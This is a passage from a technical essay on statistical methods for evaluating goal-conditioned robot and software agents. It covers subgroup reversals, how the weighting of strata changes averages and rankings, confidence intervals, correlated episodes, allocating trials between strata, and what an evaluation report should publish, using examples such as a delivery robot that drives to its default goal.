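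A similar selection effect occurs when an evaluator looks only at failures, for example to count how many ended at the default goal. Agents fail on different goals, so these counts compare them on different sets of goals. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) describes this problem for automatic judges that decide whether web agents completed their tasks. How often a judge wrongly accepts a failure depends partly on which tasks the agent fails, and weaker agents fail more of the tasks that others can solve. MESA's language following rate excludes episodes in which the robot completed nothing, so it has the same problem when used to rank policies.

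Comparisons between separately published scores can combine all of these problems. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, found that developers had submitted results for the retail part of tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, in 34 cases but for its banking part in only 18. In AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs, one of the four agents had no runs on one of the four groups of tasks. Giving equal weight to the three groups that all four agents had attempted lowered every score, by up to 5.1 points, but left the ranking unchanged. A ranking can therefore be right even when agents were scored on different mixes of tasks, but the difference is a reason to check it.

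### When both agents face the same goals

Giving every agent the same test rules out Simpson's paradox but not masking, a more ordinary problem in which a gain in one stratum hides a loss in another. When this happens, the agents' ranking depends on how the strata are weighted.

Masking is especially easy to miss when a developer compares checkpoints, which are copies of one agent saved at different points in training. Suppose 80% of test goals are near and the rest are far. From one checkpoint to the next, success on near goals rises from 70% to 95%, while success on far goals falls from 40% to 10%. The average still rises from 64% to 78%, so a developer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest average will keep the later one, which has lost three quarters of its success on far goals.

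The average rises only because most goals are near. If near goals make up a share w of the total, they add 25w points to the average, and the other goals subtract 30(1 − w) points. The two cancel when w = 54.5%, and below that share the average would fall between the same two checkpoints.

Huang turns this into a general measure, the sign-flip radius, which is the smallest change in weights that removes an agent's lead:

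radius = min Σ_i |w′_i − w_i|, such that Σ_i w′_i × d_i ≤ 0

Here d_i is the leading agent's advantage in stratum i, w_i is the stratum's current weight and w′_i is its new weight. For the checkpoints, 25.5 percentage points of weight have to move from near to far goals. The radius is twice that, 0.51, because the formula counts both the weight removed from near goals and the weight added to far goals. If one agent leads in every stratum, no weights can reverse the order and the radius is infinite.

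Some published rankings reverse after a small change in the mix of test tasks. In Fang and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA-OFT led π0.5 by 0.2 points on LIBERO's standard tasks but trailed it by 12.8 points on the new instructions. OpenVLA-OFT therefore has the higher average only if standard tasks make up more than 98.5% of the test.

Coding agents provide a less extreme case. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software problems, split very unevenly among 12 repositories. Huang compared two leading submissions that had solved 79.2% and 78.8% of the problems. Weighting each repository equally changed their scores to 76.8% and 78.0%, which reversed their order. However, the uncertainty intervals overlapped almost completely, so neither order has much support. Reweighting moved the gap by at least 2 percentage points in 31 of the 45 pairs among the top ten submissions, but most of these comparisons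 were already too close to call.

### Steady averages and unsteady goals

An average success rate can also stabilize while success on individual goals keeps changing. Åström, Topp and Malec (2025), in *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning*, tracked success on many goals while training agents that received no external reward and chose their own goals from the observations an environment can produce.

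In the simplest environment, a grid beside a cliff, agents learned all the reachable goals at about the same time. The average success rate settled near 80%, which was the maximum because agents could not remain on the 10 cliff squares out of 48.

The second environment was Frozen Lake, a slippery grid where the agent moves in its intended direction only a third of the time. The average success rate soon became fairly stable, but the researchers plotted individual goals for one agent, and its success on each swung widely. They could not tell whether the agent was forgetting goals or the slippery ice caused the swings.

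In the third environment, a car in a valley between two hills moves without any randomness, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The researchers tested a range of target positions and speeds. The average rose slowly while performance on individual goals remained unstable, so they suggested forgetting or some other instability in training. Agents sometimes learned to climb the harder hill and then lost the ability.

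Averaging alone produces some of this contrast. If success on each of 25 goals varied independently with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average would have a standard deviation of only 4 points. A flat average is therefore poor evidence that an agent has stopped changing. Åström and colleagues did not record where the agents went when they failed, so we don't know whether a default replaced the lost goals.

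### Choosing the weights

Any average needs weights, and several choices are sensible. The next table applies five of them to the two checkpoints. We count a goal as "near" if it is within 3.6 m of the dock, an area that covers about 10% of the floor. We also assume that 80% of real deliveries are near the dock and that the test contains six near goals and four far ones.

| Weights | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
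|---|---|---|
| Expected use | 64% | 78% |
| Equal for each test goal | 58% | 61% |
| Equal for each stratum | 55% | 52.5% |
| Uniform over the floor | 43% | 18.5% |
| Worst stratum only | 40% | 10% |

Weighting by expected use predicts how many deliveries will succeed. It requires a record of real commands, or a good guess at them, and the prediction goes out of date when the commands change.

Test goals are usually weighted equally because this avoids having to choose weights, but the average still depends on which goals were included in the test. Adding ten more near goals would raise the late checkpoint's score without any change to the robot. In LIBERO-Core, weighting goals by training frequency instead of equally changed the same policy's average by 15 points.

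Giving each stratum equal weight stops a long list of similar goals from dominating the average, but the result then depends on how the goals are divided. If the evaluator split the near goals into two strata with the same success rates, they would have two thirds of the weight. The early checkpoint would score 60% and the late one 67%, reversing the order in the table.

When goals are coordinates, weighting the goal space evenly avoids both problems, because area doesn't depend on anyone's list or boundaries. Written instructions have no comparable area, so this method can't be used for them. Even for a driving robot, it gives the far corners as much weight per square metre as the busiest corridor.

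The success rate in the worst stratum can be reported without choosing weights, and a fully collapsed agent scores zero on it if one stratum contains only distinguishing goals. However, one stratum of impossible goals would give every agent a zero. The measure is also biased downwards, because the lowest of several estimates is often low partly by chance. If an agent's true success rate is 50% in each of five strata and the evaluator runs 20 episodes in each, the lowest measured rate will average about 37%.

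### Success coverage and RoboDojo

Castanet and colleagues weight the goal space evenly. Their measure, success coverage, is the average chance of reaching a goal over the whole set of valid goals G*:

coverage = (1 / V) × ∫ P(agent achieves g) dg, taken over all g in G*

V is the volume of G*, and a goal is valid if the agent can reach it in principle. The integral has no simple solution, so the researchers divide the goal space into a regular grid, draw 30 random goals in each cell and average the results. Where a wall takes up most of a cell, this method gives the few valid goals there somewhat more weight than uniform sampling would.

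Success coverage clearly exposes full collapse when the default satisfies only a small part of the goal space. But Castanet and colleagues count a goal as achieved if the agent succeeds at any moment in the episode, so goals along the agent's route also add to its coverage. For one maze, they publish coverage maps from several stages of training, which show the regions the agent reaches. The average loses this information.

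Robot benchmarks usually weight tasks or groups of tasks instead. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 policies on 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The tasks fall into five dimensions, with 12 for generalization to new scenes, 8 each for precision, long tasks and open instructions, and 6 for memory. For the overall result, the researchers averaged the five dimensions rather than the 42 tasks to keep the larger dimensions from dominating. Each memory task therefore counts twice as much as each generalization task.

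The choice affects the ranking. The table compares the published scores with the scores agents would get if every task were weighted equally. The published scores run from 0 to 100 and include credit for partial progress.

| Policy | Mean of the five dimensions | Mean of the 42 tasks (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 13.07 | 12.93 |
| Spatial Forcing | 12.38 | 12.88 |
| EventVLA | 4.97 | 4.87 |
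| AHA-WAM | 4.82 | 5.00 |

Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA ranks first either way, but its lead over Spatial Forcing shrinks from 0.69 points to 0.05. Most of that lead comes from memory, where it scores 13.37 and Spatial Forcing scores 5.43. EventVLA and AHA-WAM swap positions lower in the table.

Neither average shows much about unfamiliar goals. The tasks with open instructions require skills from the training data but have goals that no training task had, so they are RoboDojo's closest equivalent to held-out goals. The best policy succeeded in 1.67% of these episodes, compared with 79.75% for human operators controlling the same robot. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA succeeded in 0.58%. If it had failed all of them, its overall success rate would have fallen only from 8.80% to 8.68%. These results don't establish collapse, since the policies also failed most of the tasks they had trained on.

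Averages can also hide differences within a dimension. Half of the generalization episodes use the standard scenes and half use random backgrounds, lighting and clutter. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA and Spatial Forcing scored nearly the same in the standard scenes (21.98 and 21.25), but Spatial Forcing scored more than four times as high in the random ones (6.98 versus 1.57).

### Restating two results on a common mix

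If two reports give success rates by stratum, a reader can correct for different mixes without running any new episodes. The method is called direct standardization:

standardized score = Σ_i w*_i × p_i

Here p_i is the agent's measured success rate in stratum i, and w*_i is a weight that the reader chooses and applies to both agents. For the two delivery robots, equal weights give 73% for F and 50% for C. On F's original mix, F scores 59.2% and C scores 26%. On C's original mix, F scores 86.8% and C scores 74%. F leads under all three weightings, as the one-line proof guarantees.

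*Causal Confirmation Measures* does the same for the kidney stones, using the mix of stone sizes among all the patients. Small stones make up 51% of that mix, which gives success rates of 83.3% for open surgery and 77.9% for the puncture method. These are almost exactly the original figures with the treatments swapped.

Both agents need episodes in every stratum with nonzero weight. If either agent has none in such a stratum, Huang either declares the comparison unsupported or restricts it to the strata that both agents attempted. That restriction changes the question and should be reported. The strata also need to be defined the same way in both sources. If one laboratory's "far" goals are 5 m from the dock and another's are 15 m away, matching the share of "far" goals leaves much of the difference in goal distance.

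Pooled scores are not enough to compare robots, because many different pairs of success rates on near and far goals give the same average. A robot that scored 74% on C's mix of near and far goals could score anything from 18.5% to 93.5% on F's mix.

### When the pooled rate is the right number

An operator may reasonably object to this reweighting. If 80% of real deliveries are near the dock and the test has the same mix, the late checkpoint will complete 78 deliveries in 100 and the early one 64. The late checkpoint is therefore the better choice for someone who wants more parcels to arrive, and its performance in the far corner matters only in proportion to how many deliveries go there. Huang likewise accepts an unadjusted score as valid for the mix of tasks behind it.

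The objection is correct about the number of deliveries if the mix of goals stays the same and all failures are equally bad. If far goals rose to half of all commands, the late checkpoint would complete 52.5% of deliveries and the early one 55%. Failures may also differ in severity, since sending a parcel to the wrong place may be worse than never sending it.

Whether an agent follows its goal doesn't depend on how often people give each command. A robot that always drives to the dock is useful in a building where most parcels go there, even though it ignores its commands. An evaluator can recommend it for that building but should not describe it as going where people send it.

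*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that repeated attempts can make a benchmark's average success rate as precise as desired. The average still doesn't show how success varies between tasks, and its precision applies only to the fixed benchmark, not to the wider range of tasks the benchmark represents.

### Which variables to group by

Grouping by distance corrected the comparison between F and C, but grouping by more variables isn't always safer. Dai and Wang prove that, for any number of factors, data can exist in which the conclusion reverses each time an analyst accounts for another factor. Different groupings may also show the same reversal. Yang, Pei and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* that between 20% and 48% of the paradoxes in several real datasets were redundant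 in this way. If a delivery robot's rarely trained goals are also its distant ones, a reversal by training count and a reversal by distance may be the same finding.

Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson’s Paradox*, argues that the right grouping depends on what causes what, which the success rates alone can't reveal. His method starts with a diagram in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. To estimate the effect of X on Y, an analyst should condition on a variable Z, meaning compare cases with the same value of Z, if it passes two tests:

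1. X does not cause Z, directly or through other variables.
2. Z blocks every back-door path, which is a path between X and Y that begins with an arrow pointing into X.

Stone size passes both tests. It influenced both the doctors' choice of treatment and the outcome, and the treatment didn't change the stone's original size.

When two robots come from separate papers, each laboratory has built its own robot and chosen its own test goals, which creates the path robot ← laboratory → goal distance → success. Comparing the robots at equal goal distances blocks that path but not others. If one laboratory also used a looser tolerance for counting a goal as reached, its robot would keep an unfair advantage at every distance.

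Variables that the agent affects fail the first test. Suppose two robot arms receive the same 100 commands. Arm P reaches the requested object 80 times and completes 50 tasks, while arm Q reaches it 20 times and completes 15. Among episodes in which the arm reached the object, Q has the higher success rate, 75% compared with 62.5%, and neither arm completes the task in the other episodes. These numbers meet the definition of Simpson's paradox, like the kidney-stone data, but here the pooled comparison of 50% with 15% is the right one because reaching the object is part of the task, and grouping by it removes most of P's advantage. Success rates for each stage of a task help find where an arm fails, but they are a poor way to rank two arms.

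When an agent chooses its own test goals, its choice determines which stratum each trial falls into. The pooled rate then correctly measures the agent's total effect on success, including the effect of choosing easy goals. An evaluator has to set the goals to measure how well the agent reaches goals that other people choose.

Pearl also explains why the reversal seems impossible. An action that raises the chance of success in every subgroup must raise it overall, provided that it doesn't change the subgroups' relative sizes. Pearl calls this the sure-thing theorem. Replacing robot C with robot F doesn't change which deliveries people request, so F must complete more of them whatever the mix of requests.

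If both agents attempt the same goals from the same starting states, with the same number of attempts at each, this protection extends to every variable fixed before an episode begins. Training frequency, distance, wording and lighting then have the same distribution for both agents, as do any unrecorded variables of this kind. Grouping episodes by any of these variables cannot produce a reversal, as long as the evaluator keeps every episode.

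## Planning the episodes and reporting the results

Dividing a test into strata leaves fewer episodes in each. If an evaluator splits 200 episodes for the delivery robot evenly across ten strata, each stratum gets only 20. If the robot succeeds in 10 of those 20, its true success rate in that stratum could plausibly be from 30% to 70%, too wide a range for most conclusions about default-goal collapse.

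### Intervals for one stratum

The range from 30% to 70% is a 95% confidence interval. If someone repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. A good choice for success rates is the Wilson interval. With k successes in n independent episodes, p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96, its two ends are

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

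*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) applies this formula to experiments with ten trials each. Even 10 successes out of 10 give an interval from 72% to 100%. The next table lists the intervals for several sample sizes.

| Episodes | Interval if half succeed | Interval if none succeed | 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24–76% | 0–28% | 30% |
| 20 | 30–70% | 0–16% | 15% |
| 50 | 37–63% | 0–7% | 6% |
| 100 | 40–60% | 0–4% | 3% |

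The last column is a shortcut for strata with no successes. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is roughly the upper 95% limit on p.

A simpler formula, p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), works badly near 0% and 100%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated robot benchmark, puts the uncertainty from ten episodes at about ±30 points near a success rate of 50% and ±19 points near 90%. The second range would extend to 109%. With no successes, the formula gives an interval of zero width. *RoboLab* recommends at least 100 episodes per task for claims about single tasks.

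Comparing two agents takes more episodes than evaluating one. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, an 80% chance of distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% requires about 356 independent trials per policy. Testing both policies from the same starting conditions can reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that detecting a 20-point difference takes 57 matched pairs, though the exact number depends on how often one policy succeeds where the other fails.

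### Repeated episodes on one goal

These calculations assume independent episodes, but episodes on the same goal tend to have the same outcome. A robot that drives to the dock when sent to the far corner will probably do so again on the next attempt.

Suppose each goal receives m episodes and the outcomes of any two have correlation ρ. If a single outcome has variance σ², the average over one goal has variance

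(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the episodes were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. The extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect. Dividing the number of episodes by it gives the number of independent episodes that would be equally informative. With six goals, ten episodes on each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 60 episodes are as informative as about 11 independent ones.

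| How the evaluator spends 60 episodes | Design effect at ρ = 0.5 | Equivalent independent episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 goals, 10 episodes each | 5.5 | 11 |
| 20 goals, 3 episodes each | 2 | 30 |
| 60 goals, 1 episode each | 1 | 60 |

More episodes on the same six goals would hardly help, because they can never give more information than 6/ρ = 12 independent episodes. It is better to spread the episodes over more goals. Two or three episodes per goal are still useful for estimating ρ or checking whether a failure repeats.

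A correlation of 0.5 is not extreme, since it arises if the robot succeeds 85% of the time on half of the goals and 15% on the other half. Collapse can push ρ higher, because the default behavior achieves some goals almost every time and others never. The earlier LIBERO-Core results, in which a policy trained on long-tailed data attempted each of ten tasks 90 times, imply a ρ of about one third. For a claim about tasks of that kind in general, those 900 episodes give only about as much information as 30 independent episodes.

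The discount doesn't apply to claims about only those ten tasks. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that support for a claim about unseen objects depends on how many objects the evaluator tried. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) similarly notes that its plots show the uncertainty that comes from the number of episodes, not the variation between tasks.

Besides goals, state carried over between episodes can also correlate their results. The simulated factory in *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) runs without resets, so each job starts from whatever state the last one left. *HolidayFactory 1.0* recommends treating a whole run as one observation or modelling the dependence between jobs, and warns that the usual corrections can be unreliable with few runs.

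If ρ is unknown, an evaluator can bootstrap by goal, drawing whole goals at random with replacement and recalculating the success rate each time. *ChunkTrust* (2026) does this with 50 tasks to compare π0.5 with and without a method for adjusting how long the robot follows each planned sequence of actions. The method raised success by 6.8 points, with an interval from 3.75 to 9.95. Treating all 4,000 episodes as independent would give nearly the same interval, because both versions attempted the same tasks and much of the difference in difficulty cancels out. Those differences don't cancel out when estimating a single agent's success rate, so treating its episodes as independent can make the interval too narrow.

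### Training seeds

Running more test episodes on the same agent can't show how much the result depends on the random seed used in training. Dash's grid agents, for example, differed only in their seed but varied widely in average success. A claim that a training method prevents collapse therefore requires several training runs, although an evaluator deciding whether one particular robot is safe to deploy needs only that robot.

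Suppose success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, and estimating each rate from 100 episodes adds random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. With three seeds, the standard error of the average is 6.5 points. Doubling the episodes reduces it to 6.1, while doubling the seeds reduces it to 4.6. The standard error is itself uncertain with so few seeds, so a 95% interval has to extend about 4.3 standard errors on each side for three seeds and 2.8 for five.

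Researchers should also report each seed's results separately. If one of three seeds collapses completely on far goals and the other two succeed 60% of the time, the average is 40%, a rate that none of the seeds had.

In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) used three seeds and also reported results by object. They fine-tuned π0.5 to pick up household objects in simulation, then tested it on six objects left out of the fine-tuning. Average success on these objects rose by up to 39 points. But on wine bottles, one of the methods that changed the policy's weights reached only 12% after 144 training tasks, well below the policy's success rate before fine-tuning. Another method, which left the policy unchanged and used a learned score to choose among its proposed actions, reached about 44%.

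The researchers give 95% intervals from a stratified bootstrap. This method usually resamples the runs within each task and keeps the tasks fixed, so the intervals don't include the uncertainty from having only six unseen objects.

### Dividing the episodes between strata

The best division of episodes depends on which number the evaluator wants to know precisely. For the overall average, the standard answer is Neyman allocation, which gives stratum h a share of the episodes proportional to

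W_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h))

W_h is the stratum's weight in the average and p_h is its expected success rate. Suppose near goals have a weight of 80% and an expected success rate of 95%, while far goals have a weight of 20% and an expected success rate of 40%. Of 240 episodes, near goals would receive 154 and far goals 86.

This is a poor division for detecting collapse. The default passes the near goals anyway, so 154 episodes would go to goals that reveal little about whether the robot follows commands. To test this, an evaluator should first decide how wide an interval is acceptable on the distinguishing goals, then run enough episodes on those goals to achieve that width. Fewer episodes on near goals are enough to check that the robot can drive at all.

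### Goals with very few episodes

Spreading the budget over many goals leaves each with only a few episodes, and a goal with 0 successes in 3 attempts tells the evaluator little by itself. Partial pooling combines each goal's own result with the average of its stratum:

estimate = (successes + κ × stratum average) / (episodes + κ)

The constant κ is the number of imaginary episodes that the stratum average contributes. In the standard model, κ = (1 − ρ)/ρ, so the average has less influence on each goal's estimate when the goals differ more from one another. With a stratum average of 40% and ρ = 0.1, κ is 9 and the estimate for the goal with 0 successes in 3 episodes is 30%. With ρ = 0.5, κ is 1 and the estimate is 10%.

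Partial pooling can hide the failure the evaluator is looking for. If it pulls the estimates for far goals toward those for near goals, a robot that never reaches the far corner will get a respectable estimated success rate there. The evaluator should therefore pool only within a stratum and report the raw counts beside the estimates.

### Strata invented after the results

Suppose a robot reaches each far goal 30% of the time, and the evaluator tests 20 such goals five times each. On average, the robot will fail all five attempts on three or four of them by chance. If the evaluator then notices that three of these goals lie near a window, they might report a "window" stratum with 0 successes in 15 episodes. The 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 20% for the success rate in that stratum, although the true rate is 30%.

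Testing many groupings causes the same problem. If an evaluator tries ten independent ways of dividing the goals and none of them matters, at least one has about a 40% chance of showing a difference at the usual 5% significance level. Surprising groups are worth investigating, but the evidence for them should come from new episodes rather than the ones that suggested them.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a protocol that guards against related problems. The evaluators write down the success criteria before the test, and someone else scores the episodes. They match the starting conditions and alternate between policies in one session, without the scorer knowing which policy is running. The strata, their boundaries and the baselines also belong in the record written before the test.

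### Testing on fewer tasks

Robot time and model calls are expensive, so evaluators often run only part of a benchmark. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, tested how early an evaluator could stop and still reach the full benchmark's conclusion about whether one agent beat another by more than a chosen margin. Huang took completed results from four benchmarks for software agents and revealed the tasks gradually in different orders.

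A share of the tasks was considered large enough if it met four conditions. Wrong conclusions in favour of an agent could be at most 5%, as could wrong conclusions against it. At most 5% of conclusions could be reached before the tasks covered every group in roughly its usual proportion, and at most 25% of comparisons could remain undecided.

| Benchmark | Tasks needed, any lead | Lead above 5 points | Lead above 10 points |
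|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| τ-bench | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | Not enough at 95% | 55% | 35% |

No single share of a benchmark's tasks is always enough for a reliable comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, using a quarter of the tasks rarely led to a wrong conclusion, but only because 94% of comparisons remained undecided. The way tasks were grouped also mattered. On SWE-bench Lite, grouping them by difficulty as well as by repository left most comparisons undecided even with 75% of the tasks.

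Running the cheapest quarter of the τ-bench tasks cost only 11.5% as much as running them all, but this selection never covered the three service areas properly. It also failed to identify the better agent in four of the five cases where one led by more than 5 points. For a delivery robot, the cheapest goals are often short trips to familiar places, so choosing goals by cost could remove most of the distinguishing goals.

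Neyman allocation reduced the number of tasks needed to detect any lead on SWE-bench Lite to 75% of the benchmark. However, Huang calculated the allocation from the completed results. A real evaluator would need a pilot test or older results to estimate how much results vary within each group.

These figures measure how closely a subset agrees with the full benchmark, which may contain few distinguishing goals. If so, a subset that reproduces the benchmark's ranking will have the same weakness.

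### Choosing the next robot trial

Another way to run fewer episodes is to choose each one based on earlier results. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, tested this on a physical robot arm running a fine-tuned version of π0. The arm had to pick up a block, set a cup upright, or take the lid off a pot and put a block inside. The researchers varied the object's position on an 11 × 11 grid, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint, and ran all 2,331 feasible combinations, each taking about a minute.

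They then used these results to simulate tests limited to 100 trials, the first 30 of which were random. After that, a statistical model predicted the robot's score for every untried combination and selected one that would be especially informative, for example where its prediction was most uncertain. This method typically matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials. On a measure that also rewards realistic uncertainty, it needed 50 to 65 fewer.

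The method saves effort by sharing information between similar combinations, much as partial pooling does. That could be a weakness with default-goal collapse, where success may stop abruptly at the edge of the default's tolerance. Liao and colleagues varied the scene but not the command, so their experiment doesn't show whether the method would find such an edge. An evaluator who tries it on goals should keep a random sample in every stratum. The plain average of actively chosen trials is also a biased estimate of the success rate, because the method favours some combinations.

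### A worked evaluation

Suppose an evaluator tests a delivery robot once on each of 240 goals. Before the test, the evaluator divides the goals into three groups and measures the default pass rate for each group by scoring recorded trips to the dock. The rate is 2% in two of the groups because the robot occasionally stops partway through a trip and happens to be near a test goal.

| Test goals | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval | Default pass rate |
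|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving to the dock also satisfies them | 114 of 120 | 95% | 90–98% | 95% |
| Close to a rarely trained goal | 21 of 60 | 35% | 24–48% | 2% |
| Far from every trained goal | 3 of 60 | 5% | 2–14% | 2% |
| All goals | 138 of 240 | 57.5% | 51–64% | 48.5% |
| All except the first group | 24 of 120 | 20% | 14–28% | 2% |

The first group accounts for 114 of the 138 successes but provides no evidence that the robot uses its commands. A robot that always drives to the dock would be expected to succeed in 114 of these episodes, and so would one that follows every command and arrives 95% of the time. The result also fits a robot that follows only some commands, so running more episodes with these goals would not distinguish between them.

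In the second group, a robot pursuing its default would succeed about once in 60 episodes, but this one succeeded 21 times. Even if the default pass rate were really 5% rather than 2%, the lower end of the interval would be far above it. The robot therefore uses its commands on at least some of these goals. Correcting the 35% for the default pass rate gives (0.35 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02) = 34%, so it followed an estimated third or more of the commands. It may have followed many others but failed before reaching the goal.

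The third group is harder to interpret because its interval includes the default pass rate of 2%. A robot that always pursued its default goal would succeed three or more times in about 12% of such tests. The robot may occasionally reach distant goals by following the command, but three successes are not enough to show that. If its true pass rate in this group is 5%, the evaluator would need roughly 230 episodes for a good chance of distinguishing it from 2%.

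The success rate also doesn't show why the 57 episodes in this group failed, so the evaluator has to check where they ended. If 50 of the 57 ended at the dock, the robot was mostly pursuing its default goal. If most ended partway along the correct route, the problem was mostly a lack of skill.

The overall success rate of 57.5% is above the overall default pass rate of 48.5%, but this comparison doesn't show in which groups the robot followed its commands. The overall rate also depends on the mix of goals, and would be 45% if the three groups were weighted equally. Excluding the first group gives 20%, which is a better measure of command following but still averages a group at 35% with one at 5%.

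The intervals would be much wider if each of the last two groups contained only six goals, with ten episodes on each. At ρ = 0.5, the interval would run from about 14% to 64% for the second group and from about 1% to 33% for the third. The evaluator could still conclude that the robot uses its commands near rarely trained goals, but couldn't tell whether it almost never succeeds on distant goals or succeeds a third of the time.

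The robot seems to use its commands on goals close to rarely trained ones, where it succeeds about 35% of the time. On goals far from its training, we can't detect any improvement over its default in this test, and we can't tell why from the success rates.

### Reading other patterns

Other evaluations will produce different combinations of results. In the next table, "the default" means the default behaviour the evaluator recorded before the test.

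| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| High success where the default passes, and success close to the default pass rate elsewhere | The agent may have collapsed, and nothing shows that it uses its goal | Whether it pursued the default or tried and failed to reach the commanded goal |
| Success well above the default pass rate near trained goals only | The agent uses its goal in that region | Why it fails further away |
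| Success well above the default pass rate in every group | The agent uses its goal across the tested range | Whether undisclosed training data contained similar goals |
| Moderate success in every group, whatever the default pass rate | The agent probably follows its goal with limited skill | Which part of the task causes the failures |
| Success well below the default pass rate where the default passes | The agent is not simply carrying out the recorded default | Whether it has another default, or follows its goal clumsily |
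| Good average success in a group, all of it from a few goals | The agent can reach those goals | Whether a second, unrecorded default satisfies them |
| Low success, with most failed episodes ending at the default goal | The agent has collapsed on those goals | Whether it could reach them if it tried |
| An interval that includes both the default pass rate and a useful success rate | Neither conclusion | Nearly everything, until the evaluator tests more goals |

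### A minimal report

A reader can check most of these conclusions if the evaluator publishes:

- the successes and episodes for each goal, with the place or task where failed episodes ended
- the success test, including its tolerance and time limit
- the strata, the rule that assigns goals to them, and the date when the evaluator fixed both
- the default pass rate and any other baseline for each stratum
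- the weights behind every average
- an interval for each stratum, and whether it treats episodes, goals or training runs as the independent units

A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of trials, because 50% could mean 5 of 10 or 500 of 1,000. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, even RoboArena, a project that ran thousands of robot episodes at seven institutions, reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials for each policy.

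Matthews and colleagues set a good example of reporting results by goal with CraftaxGC, their goal-conditioned version of Craftax. They list one agent's success rate, averaged over five training seeds, on each of the 136 goals in a simpler version of the game and the 512 in the full one. They also plot learning curves for every method and goal.

The listed success rates for the 136 goals average about 75%, but few goals have rates near that figure. The agent reached 93 goals at least 90% of the time and 28 goals 0% of the time, to two decimal places. The remaining 15 were in between. The 28 goals at 0% include collecting iron and making iron tools.

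The full list also lets readers group the goals themselves and see differences that an average would hide. In the larger game, the agent succeeded 81% of the time when told to have exactly two arrows and 69% when told to have four, but only 1% for one or three. This is probably because the game produces arrows in pairs. Someone who saw only the 38% average for the four goals might conclude that the agent was mediocre at collecting arrows.

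The plots for individual goals also showed a weakness in the researchers' own method. Their basic version, which learns about every goal from each step of experience, had a higher average than the older methods in the full game but often did worse on easy goals. They combined it with a conventional network that takes the commanded goal as an input, which removed most of the problem.

The lists would be more useful for detecting collapse if they included the number of test episodes per goal and a goal-blind baseline. Without the number of episodes, a reader can't calculate an upper limit on the true success rate for goals listed at 0%. The baseline is needed because, as Matthews and colleagues mention, an agent achieves many of the goals at every time step, whatever its command. A success rate of 100% for standing next to grass may therefore be weak evidence that the agent followed the command.

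The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues published with their test of the empty airline agent, covers some of the same items. Its 13 reporting items include open data and code, the effect of known flaws on the scores, statistical significance, guidance on interpreting the results, and baselines from humans and trivial agents. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks, and none met every reporting item. MLE-bench included statistical significance but no result for a trivial agent, and τ-bench included neither.

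The checklist is for agent benchmarks in general, so it doesn't require results broken down by how often a goal appeared in training or by its distance from trained goals. An agent that does nothing would satisfy the checklist's item on trivial agents, but a report on the delivery robot should include one that drives well and always goes to the dock.
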